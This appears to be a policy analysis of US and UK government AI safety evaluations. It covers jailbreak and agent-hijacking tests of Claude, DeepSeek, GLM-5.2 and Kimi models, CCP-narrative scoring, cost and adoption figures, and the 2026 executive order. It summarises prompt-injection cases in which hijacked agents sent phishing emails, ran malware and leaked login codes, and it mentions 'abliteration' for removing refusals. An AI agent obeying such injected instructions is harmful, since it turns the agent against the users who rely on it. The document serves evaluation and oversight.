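US AISI used only HarmBench, with the same three categories, but graded the answers in more detail. It tried four attacks from the public internet, its own red-teaming and UK AISI, with little or no modification. One was UK AISI's main attack, so both institutes used it on the same model but measured the results differently.

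US AISI's automated grader scored each answer from 1 to 5. An unhelpful answer got a 1, one with a few specific details but gaps in the explanation got a 3, and one with exceptional detail, including steps, examples and alternatives, got a 5. The grader was an unreleased version of Anthropic's new Sonnet that did not refuse harmful requests, since an ordinary model might have refused to grade the most harmful answers.

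US AISI started with a grader from earlier research, but it often gave perfect marks to answers that staff thought were not very helpful. Staff then graded 50 answers by hand and adjusted the grader until it agreed with them more often. The adjusted grader gave the same score as staff for 32 of the 50 answers and was one point away for 15. It scored 14 answers higher than staff did and four lower. Agreement might be worse on other answers, because US AISI tuned and tested the grader on the same 50. Staff also graded by intuition, without fixed criteria.

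Without an attack, 98% of the answers scored 1. Under each of the four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5, and at least 14% scored 5. The grader tended to score generously, so the true shares may be somewhat lower, but that can't explain a change from almost no help to detailed help in half of the cases. The attacks produced helpful answers in all three categories, including chemical and biological weapons.

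A detailed answer can still be wrong. US AISI's criteria mention accuracy, but the grader had no answer key and could only judge whether an answer seemed accurate. UK AISI makes the same point about its own tests and suggests that future tests directly measure the quality of answers to clearly malicious requests, especially difficult ones. US AISI's result therefore shows that jailbreaks got Sonnet to give detailed, well-organised answers, but not whether someone could have acted on them. The biology and hacking tests are better evidence on that question.

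The results also depend on how hard the institutes tried to break the safeguards. Many people could use public attacks with minor changes, so high scores for these attacks are worrying. Low scores would have given only limited reassurance, because a well-funded attacker could spend longer and find a stronger attack. US AISI suggests that future tests record how much time and information an attacker needs to construct a jailbreak, which would help show who could do it. It also thinks that monitoring a released model may give more reliable evidence than testing before release.

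### Why the o1 report may have no safeguard section

A month later, US AISI and UK AISI published the o1 report without safeguard results. The mitigations missing from OpenAI's early version are a plausible reason, since a jailbreak test could have made o1 look easier to misuse than the released product. But the institutes don't give this as their reason for leaving safeguards out. They mention the missing mitigations only as a limit on the results they published.

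Lack of time could also explain the omission, since staff had to run the full set of tests twice. The institutes narrowed their disclaimer accordingly. In the Sonnet report, they wrote that they had measured "model capabilities and safeguards", but in the o1 report they mentioned only "model capabilities".

### When the user is the target

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, and the likely victims are other people. Agent hijacking may instead harm the user, for example when an agent that reads their email forwards a password to a stranger.

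The joint report on Sonnet contains no hijacking test, but the US AI Safety Institute, as the American institute was first called, was already working on the subject. Its *AgentDojo-Inspect* is software for research into hijacking and defences against it. The institute's interest in protecting users therefore predates its reports on Chinese models.

In a blog post, CAISI reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but that the success rate rose dramatically when evaluators wrote new attacks specifically for this model. Real attackers would also tailor their attacks to the model, so a test that only repeats old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. The institutes' jailbreak tests on Sonnet also used attacks not tuned for the new version, and probably understated what an attacker could do.

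### DeepSeek's models

CAISI published its first hijacking results on Chinese models in its September 2025 report on DeepSeek. It found that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. According to NIST, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details, all in a simulated environment. CAISI ran these tests with AgentDojo, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025).

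A user can't tell from a ratio alone how often an agent would be fooled. A ratio of 12 could mean that one agent falls for 12% of attacks and another for 1%, or that the rates are 60% and 5%. NIST's announcement of the report includes the ratio but not the two rates. It also doesn't identify which of the four American reference models count as "frontier" models for this comparison. That matters because one of them, gpt-oss, is itself an open-weight model, and another, GPT-5-mini, is a smaller version of GPT-5.

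*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. This factor of about nine doesn't conflict with the factor of 12, because it concerns a different DeepSeek model and a single task.

CAISI also tested jailbreaks. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong reports ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, which may cover all three DeepSeek models or particular kinds of request. CAISI's figures are the better ones to cite for R1-0528, though both sets show a very large gap.

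The comparison may not apply to people who use DeepSeek's app. According to Ticong, CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service, so any filters DeepSeek adds to that service would not have taken effect. The set-up is right for a business that hosts the model itself.

The DeepSeek report also had a different audience from the joint reports. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI had said their comparisons between models were inappropriate for deciding which model to use in the real world. A year later, NIST warned that DeepSeek's security shortcomings and censorship could endanger application developers, consumers and national security, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The agencies had mainly examined whether a malicious user could misuse Sonnet, but CAISI also examined whether DeepSeek was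 safe for the people and companies that adopted it.

Politicians also read the report as a warning about adopting DeepSeek. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* suggested that the report could strengthen efforts in Congress to ban DeepSeek on government devices, and quoted Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, who hoped it would win more support from both parties for such a bill. A ban would limit government adoption but do little to stop a criminal from using DeepSeek at home.

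Jailbreak scores measure both the danger from malicious users and a risk to businesses that deploy the model. For example, a company that builds a customer service agent on an easily jailbroken model may find customers using the agent for phishing. CAISI could therefore keep the jailbreak test while changing the purpose of the report.

### The hijacking competition

Hijacking appears to be a problem for frontier models generally, not mainly for Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. In a public competition hosted by Gray Swan, participants tried to hijack 13 frontier models in several kinds of setting, including agents that write code and agents that operate a computer. CAISI, UK AISI and several AI companies worked with Gray Swan to analyse the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts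 and hijacked every model at least once.

With so many attempts, even a model that rarely failed was likely to fail at least once. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000, and a model that failed on average once in 10,000 attacks would still have had an 85% chance of at least one failure. The finding that no model was immune matters to anyone whose agent reads messages from strangers, but it doesn't show that all 13 were equally risky.

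The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not always more secure, so buyers can't assume that the model with the best test scores is also the hardest to hijack. CAISI presents such comparisons as a way to inform users about the risks of models they might adopt, which was also the purpose of its DeepSeek comparisons.

After the competition, the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models and in other scenarios. Some families of attacks worked widely, possibly because models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. An evaluator with little time would therefore do better to start with attacks that have worked on a robust model, since attacks collected from less robust models would be expected to fail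 against more robust ones.

CAISI helped design the analysis and will receive data from the competition, including the participants' attack strategies, which it plans to use in its own tests. Human attackers are useful to evaluators because, unlike a fixed list of attacks, they can adapt to each model as they go. Developers can also train their models against a list once it is public.

### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

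CAISI's July 2026 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 discusses dangers to users under agent security and dangers from users in a separate section on safeguards. The hijacking results were fairly good, and the jailbreak results were mixed.

CAISI tested for hijacking with its private HijackEval, in which an agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Evaluators hid attacks in this material and checked whether the agent carried out any part of the attacker's task. They used 31 public attacks, four attacker tasks and three hiding places. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, they first picked the attack that worked best on a separate set of scenarios, then used it in the real test. This imitates an attacker who practises first, and it avoids inflating the score with an attack that happened to do well on the test itself.

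None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This adaptive test is closer to a real attack, but it covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. HijackEval differs from the test CAISI used in 2025, so the two results can't be compared to measure how much GLM-5.2 improves on DeepSeek's "12 times".

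CAISI tested cyber safeguards with 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. For each model, it also tried the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without the jailbreak. The jailbreak tended to reduce the useful detail in the model's answers, which CAISI measured by counting keywords relevant to each request. A jailbreak that makes answers vaguer is of little use to an attacker, even if the model refuses less often.

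The same safeguards had no effect in a test where the requests did not mention a malicious purpose. CAISI gave each model ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench and counted how many messages it completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Professional security testers write exploits too, so helping with these tasks is not necessarily wrong. But an attacker can leave out the reason for a request, and GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend heavily on the request being openly malicious.

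In biology, GLM-5.2 answered a larger share of sensitive questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. This was true even without a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The evaluation counted a detailed but wrong answer the same as a useful one. The gap with the American models therefore comes mostly from which questions each model refuses without a jailbreak, and much less from how easily an attacker can break its refusals. Z.ai could narrow the gap by training the model to refuse more, but this would make it somewhat less useful to biologists with legitimate questions.

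CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, including any separate filters for particular subjects. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, because that is how they would run if users hosted them. Some of the American models' advantage may therefore come from filters rather than training. A company hosting GLM-5.2 could add filters, but a criminal hosting it would have no reason to.

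### Kimi K3 and the limits of refusals in open-weight models

UK AISI and CAISI observed that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the hacking tests, which matches GLM-5.2's behaviour on the ExploitBench tasks. They did not test Kimi K3 with a list of harmful requests or with jailbreaks.

The finding is narrower than a proper refusal test would have produced. The institutes didn't test Kimi K3 on openly malicious requests, which GLM-5.2 mostly refused, so Kimi K3 might refuse them too. They also ran the American models with system-level safeguards off, so the assessment can't show whether those models would have been stricter. It does show that users don't need a jailbreak to get Kimi K3 to work on an ordinary hacking task.

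Even a perfect refusal score would offer limited protection once a model's weights are public. Users can then change the model's parameters to remove its tendency to refuse, for example through "abliteration", which CAISI mentions in its GLM-5.2 report. CAISI did not test any model modified this way, so its results cover only misuse through prompts.

This caveat matters more for the jailbreak tests than for the hijacking tests. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 has good reason to remove its refusals, so the jailbreak scores mainly show how well the model resists people who can't or won't do that. A business that downloads it to read customers' emails wants it to resist hijacking, and a stranger who sends one of those emails can't alter the business's copy. The hijacking scores therefore remain useful after the weights are released, unless the business weakens the model by retraining it for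 its own purposes.

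## Political answers, cost and adoption in the reports on Chinese models

In its 2025 report on DeepSeek, CAISI asked models about Chinese history and politics and measured how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Neither institute published this kind of test in 2024. The report also compares the models' costs and download counts, which affect how many people a flawed model reaches.

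### The questions and the score

CAISI asked the models 190 questions in both English and Chinese about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The models had to answer in their own words. A multiple-choice test would have listed the CCP's version among the options, so it couldn't have shown whether a model would raise that version unprompted. CAISI compared the results with those of its American reference models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

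NIST announced that CAISI had built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but did not name the people who wrote the political questions. Their judgement matters because someone had to decide which CCP claims are inaccurate or misleading. A denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre is easy to classify, but a territorial claim is harder because much depends on whether the model presents it as China's position or as settled fact.

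In its later post on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI calls the result a "CCP alignment score" and defines it as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question. An answer that repeats one of a question's four talking points would score 25%, and CAISI would then average the scores over the whole set. A low overall score could come from a few answers that repeat all the talking points or from many that repeat a small share of them.

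A model that refuses to discuss a subject presumably repeats no talking points, so by this definition it could look uncensored. This could happen with DeepSeek, which often replied that it was unable to answer when the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) asked it about remarks by the Chinese diplomat Lu Shaye on the Baltic states.

### What "four times as many" compares

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American reference models did, though the underlying rates were low. According to Ticong, DeepSeek V3.1 aligned with misleading CCP talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% of the time in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. That is roughly twice the American rate in English and four to six times the rate in Chinese. The overall figure of four also covers the other two DeepSeek models,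 one of which, R1-0528, CAISI later described as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

The English difference could be partly chance. If the 190 questions are independent and each model answered once, the standard error is at most about 1.6 percentage points at a rate of 5% and 1.1 points at 2.5%, so the 2.5-point gap is a little more than one standard error of the difference. The Chinese gap, about 9.5 points, is more than three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

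### Kimi K2 Thinking and the reports without the test

CAISI enlarged the question set and added Spanish and Arabic when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking. The model aligned with about 26% of the CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was similar to R1-0528's.

The 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12%, because CAISI warns that the new questions make the scores incompatible with those in the DeepSeek report. The difference therefore doesn't show whether Chinese models are becoming more censored. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, claims that CAISI has found the alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. CAISI's published results don't support this. Kimi K2 Thinking, released about five months after R1-0528, matched it in Chinese and was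 "relatively uncensored" in English.

The evidence that DeepSeek tightened its controls from one model to the next is better for its earlier models. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released by June 2025.

CAISI has published no political results since its report on Kimi K2 Thinking. Its later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't include the political test and, less surprisingly, neither does the UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, which dealt almost entirely with hacking.

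In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the missing results and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, as the administration's AI Action Plan had directed (Khanna, 2026). Newspapers reported that summer on an order to stop publishing assessments, but the order can't explain the first omission, because the V4 Pro report had already come out in May. CAISI may have dropped the test, or it may still run it without publishing the scores.

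The gap matters because newer Chinese models may behave differently. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, describes a test in which the benchmarking company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively. One answer does not make the model unbiased, but it shows that Chinese origin alone does not reliably predict a model's answers.

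### What the test establishes about Chinese models

Independent studies agree with CAISI that many Chinese models favour the government's positions, although how strongly they do so depends heavily on the questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models accept Beijing's claim to Taiwan, and all six Chinese models failed. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English, and the best of the six, MiniMax M2, scored five in Chinese and six in English. These models look far more biased on ten questions about Taiwan than V3.1 does on 190 questions about many subjects, so a percentage from either test means little unless the reader knows the questions.

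A study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* used more than 100 questions about Chinese state policy. According to Investor.bg's *Китайските AI чатботове цензурират политически чувствителни въпроси*, a Bulgarian news report, the researchers flagged refusals as well as inaccurate answers, so a refusal would not be mistaken for neutrality. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22% of the time, compared with at most 10% for the models from outside China. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were inaccurate only 8% of the time.

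The researchers warned that state pressure may not explain every difference. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI companies to uphold "core socialist values", but a model may also pick up the government's views from being trained mainly on Chinese text. CAISI's score can't separate the two causes. The cause makes no difference to a user who receives a false answer, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a company deliberately censored its model.

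American models appear to have a milder form of the same problem. *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, a Gold Report newsletter that draws on press reports, describes a *Nature* study of two Claude models and two OpenAI systems. The models rarely produced pro-Beijing talking points in English but were much more likely to do so when researchers asked the same questions in Chinese, where state media make up more of the available text. This may partly explain why the American models in CAISI's test did not score zero.

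It is also uncertain how much of the bias comes from a model's parameters and how much from the service around it. DeepSeek's online filters played no part in CAISI's political results or its jailbreak tests. However, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 China-sensitive questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 differed markedly from a set of mostly Western models, while the version hosted by Amazon did not. Models with the same name can evidently behave differently depending on who hosts them and how.

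### Why one government's narratives can't measure bias in general

The same study tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 questions about sensitive American political topics and found no significant difference from the Western models. R1's slant was therefore specific to China. A different model could score 0% on CAISI's questions and still give slanted answers about American elections, abortion or the war in Gaza, because CAISI didn't ask about them.

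The study's comparison measures only how far a model's answers differ from those of the other models, a weakness noted in its text. Comparing against Chinese models might have given a different result, and the method could miss a bias that all of the models share.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses a more careful design, pairing each of 32 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects with a similar question about another country. The question about Tiananmen Square, for example, is paired with one about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, and the question about Xinjiang with one about the American internment of people of Japanese descent. The pairs separate political censorship from general caution, because a model that avoids all painful history would avoid both questions. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese question and answered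 the other. This criterion is loose, since only one of several models has to meet it.

Paired questions would also be a fair way to test American models, whose answers may differ by country. A study for Meta's oversight board, also described by the Gold Report, found that models from four American companies were less willing to criticise authoritarian governments than democratic ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. This may be partly to protect users in countries where they could be jailed for such a flyer.

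In the eleven publications in the table, American models were asked political questions only for comparison, and only about China. The Estonian intelligence service also compared DeepSeek with Western systems, but its published examples concern DeepSeek's answers about China and the Baltic states. The US government has addressed political bias in American models through purchasing rules. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but it doesn't test any model.

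### Persuasion in British research

The UK institute dropped bias and free speech as subjects when it changed its name in 2025, but it still studies how AI can influence people's opinions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers at the institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are good evidence of persuasion because giving money is a bigger commitment than ticking a box in a survey.

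Hackenburg and colleagues tested a capability, namely how well AI can change people's minds when someone uses it for that purpose. CAISI's political questions test behaviour, measuring whether a model repeats a government's claims when nobody has asked it to take sides. A model could score perfectly on CAISI's questions and still produce very effective propaganda for whoever writes its instructions, while one that recites party slogans may convince nobody.

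### How CAISI compares costs

NIST announced in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. However, Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that Chinese developers charge far less than their global competitors for high-end products.

The finding depends on a single pair of models. Axios and Ticong report that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. Luong's claim can also be true, because developers charge by the token, and a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it reasons at length or takes many steps. iHLS reports that CAISI matched the models by performance, not size, so it could compare V3.1 with the small GPT-5-mini.

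CAISI explained how it compares costs in more detail in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It first excluded every American model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then ran both models on the same tasks and used the developers' prices to calculate each model's average cost on the tasks both had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

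The wide range is partly due to how developers set prices. An agent rereads the record of its work at every step, and developers charge a lower, "cached" rate for text that the model has recently processed. The prices per million tokens were:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Suppose each model needs 100,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 of output for a task. V4 Pro would cost about 24 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 17. If each also rereads 5 million cached tokens, V4 Pro would cost 32 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 54. DeepSeek's model is therefore cheaper for long agent tasks, while OpenAI's may be cheaper for short questions. The average cost over several benchmarks depends on the mix of tasks.

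CAISI counts only the tasks that both models solved, which makes the comparison clean but leaves out what users spend on failed attempts. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success on average, if the user keeps trying. A model that costs $1.50 and always succeeds is the better buy, but CAISI's method would rank it as more expensive. The calculation also applies to people who pay the developer for access, whereas a company that runs V4 Pro on its own computers pays for hardware and electricity.

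In 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek was the more expensive choice. Seven months later, CAISI found that DeepSeek's new model was more cost-efficient than American models of similar ability. CAISI's publication of both results suggests that it did not choose the method to favour American companies. The change also fits the 2025 report's warning, noted by MeriTalk, that its results were preliminary.

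### Downloads and the spread of Chinese models

NIST measured adoption mainly through downloads. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025, when the company released R1. A new product can grow that much and still have few users.

CAISI made a more useful comparison for Kimi K2 Thinking by counting each model's downloads from the sharing platform Hugging Face in its first month. Kimi had 10% as many as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the American model had more than twice as many as R1.

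Chinese models lead on other measures of adoption. According to Ticong, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in CAISI's comparison received in its first month. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* describes a study of Hugging Face in which Chinese developers accounted for 44.2% of downloads of popular new models and American developers for 27.9%.

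None of these figures measures the number of users. One person may download a model several times and automated software may download it thousands of times, while a company can download it once and serve a million customers. OpenRouter's query counts are closer to actual use but cover only one service.

Cost and adoption belong in a risk report because a biased or easily hijacked model does little harm if nobody uses it, and a cheap model is likely to spread. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes this argument in a joint report on Chinese models published in November, which compares them with network equipment from Huawei. In 2012, a congressional committee warned that the equipment was a threat, but American carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. The analogy is imperfect, since a company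 can replace a language model far more easily than a phone network.

CAISI's later reports include less on cost and adoption. The V4 Pro report compares costs but not adoption. The GLM-5.2 report covers neither, and gives only Z.ai's revenue and market value as background.

Even a good count of downloads would be hard to combine with a political score, because people modify open-weight models. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, according to Luong. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment by the American company CTGT, which trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. One of DeepSeek's models had answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model answered that there was. CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells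 customised models, and its experiment covers only one way of adapting a model. But if the result holds more widely, many users of models derived from Chinese ones may never see the censorship that CAISI measured in the originals.

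## Results governments did not publish, and what developers report in their place

Both governments test more than they publish, so any "absent" cell in the table of eleven publications may mark a test that was run but not published. CAISI may still be running its political test, for example. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another testing process, which is classified from the start. Where a government publishes nothing, most of the evidence comes from the companies whose models it tested.

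### The biology results of 2024

Both joint reports state that UK AISI tested the model's biological abilities but was not publishing its findings. On the day the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report came out, MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that only the American biology results were public. UK AISI did publish its hacking and engineering results for the same two models, so it must have decided about biology separately.

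An institute has good reason to withhold all its results in a risk area whatever they show, so withholding them isn't a sign that they were alarming. Even a reassuring report could help an attacker, for example by showing which steps a model handles well enough to be trusted. Publishing sample questions would also spoil a private test, though US AISI didn't have this problem because LAB-Bench was already public. And if an institute withheld only its alarming results, people would soon learn to treat any missing results as alarming.

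UK AISI later pooled biology results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which showed the public how fast these abilities were growing but not what any one model could do.

The 2024 reports are unusual in mentioning the withheld tests. Without that statement, UK AISI would appear not to have tested Sonnet and o1 in biology. No later publication in the table has a comparable note about a whole hazard area, so an "absent" cell from 2025 or 2026 could mean either that the evaluator withheld its results or that it did not test the area.

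### What CAISI tests without publishing

In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) described CAISI's testing in more general terms. The testing included assessing models for dual-use abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology. The table compares the work listed in the slides with the results CAISI has published on named models since September 2025.

| Work listed in March 2026 | Published results on named models |
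|---|---|
| Software engineering | In every report except the one on Kimi K3 |
| Cyber | In every report |
| Biology | No capability score, only a test of refusals for GLM-5.2 |
| Chemistry | None |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Agent security | DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 |

The slide is weaker evidence than the British statement of 2024, because it describes a programme and doesn't show that CAISI ran a biology test on any particular model. But CAISI presented this as work it does, not as a plan, so at least some of the missing biology and chemistry results probably exist.

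By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five reports covering seven models, including the two joint reports of 2024. Even if each of those seven models counts as a separate evaluation, more than 30 evaluations have no public report. CAISI hasn't explained what it counts as one evaluation. If it counts each round of testing on the same model separately, the number of models with no report could be much smaller than 30.

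Governments broke no promise to the public by not publishing these results. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The companies agreed to give the government access, and the government could choose whether to publish the results.

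The agreements of May 2026 made publication less likely. With them, the center had early access to models from five large developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The center also renegotiated its older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the testing would take place in classified environments and cover national security risks, while The Decoder wrote only that the agreements allow classified testing. If staff do test a model in a classified environment, they will probably need approval to publish even a harmless result.

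### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed executive order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

The first is a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies must set the capability threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in designing the process.

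The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is likely to be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though many summaries describe them as coming before public release. If a developer gives a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could begin at the start of September, two months before the public gets the model. A developer that releases to everyone at once would presumably give the government 30 days at most.

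The order expressly creates no licence or permit, so a developer can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service saw this as a possible gap in coverage, along with a narrow definition of covered models and a review too short to find the risks. It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. The government is evidently willing to compel companies in some cases, which makes its classified judgements about models matter more to them.

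Hacking is the only ability the order directs the agencies to measure. On this wording, a model that could greatly help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The order doesn't stop the government from testing models' biological abilities under CAISI's separate agreements, but it sets no deadline, threshold or process for doing so.

The order also includes little about publishing results. It directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention the public. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory,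 check the evaluation standards, while agencies with security clearance keep the final decision. This would add time and cost, but it would provide a second opinion without making the tests public.

### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that officials had halted CAISI's publications while the government implemented the order. The Hindustan Times reprint names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. White House officials also told CAISI to remove the announcement of its May agreements, which may explain why the page disappeared.

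The account relies on unnamed sources, and the White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it. She said the whole administration was working closely together. The reporting also describes a dispute over who should control model testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI had spoken to the administration about preserving CAISI's power. Officials unhappy with Cairncross had a motive to describe the instruction in the worst light, although later events suggest it was real.

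Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded to the reports by writing to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

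The timing of CAISI's reports is the opposite of what one would expect from the reported instruction. CAISI published the two July reports while the government was still implementing the order, and it appears to have published none on a named model since the order's main deadline passed.

The July reports may reflect an exception for Chinese models. CAISI could get both models without a confidential agreement, and reports on weaknesses in Chinese models served a purpose that Budd and the administration shared. CAISI also published the Kimi K3 assessment jointly with the British institute, which takes no instructions from the White House. Officials may also have relaxed the instruction after complaints like Budd's, but no public document shows which explanation is correct.

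Chinese developers kept releasing models after July, so an exception for Chinese models can't explain the lack of published results since then. Officials may have withdrawn the exception, or the center may have had too few staff to continue. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, staff have left and the director who replaced Collin Burns resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director.

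Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out that the July assessment of Kimi K3 compares the Chinese model with the average of top American models, which it doesn't name. The GLM-5.2 report, also from July, gives a separate score for each American model. Readers of the Kimi K3 assessment can learn how far Kimi K3 trails the leaders but not which company's model is the most dangerous. The omission may have had an ordinary purpose, for example to keep a short report simple.

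AP's two sources, both former officials, also said the center now reports informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The story contains no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have difficulty noticing one because there are no new reports to compare with earlier ones.

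### The confidential framework

On 3 August, an official told Axios that the White House's voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" the White House had set, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, several large technology companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) called the current draft, so the text may still have been open to changes. Forlini also reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only participating companies would know the details.

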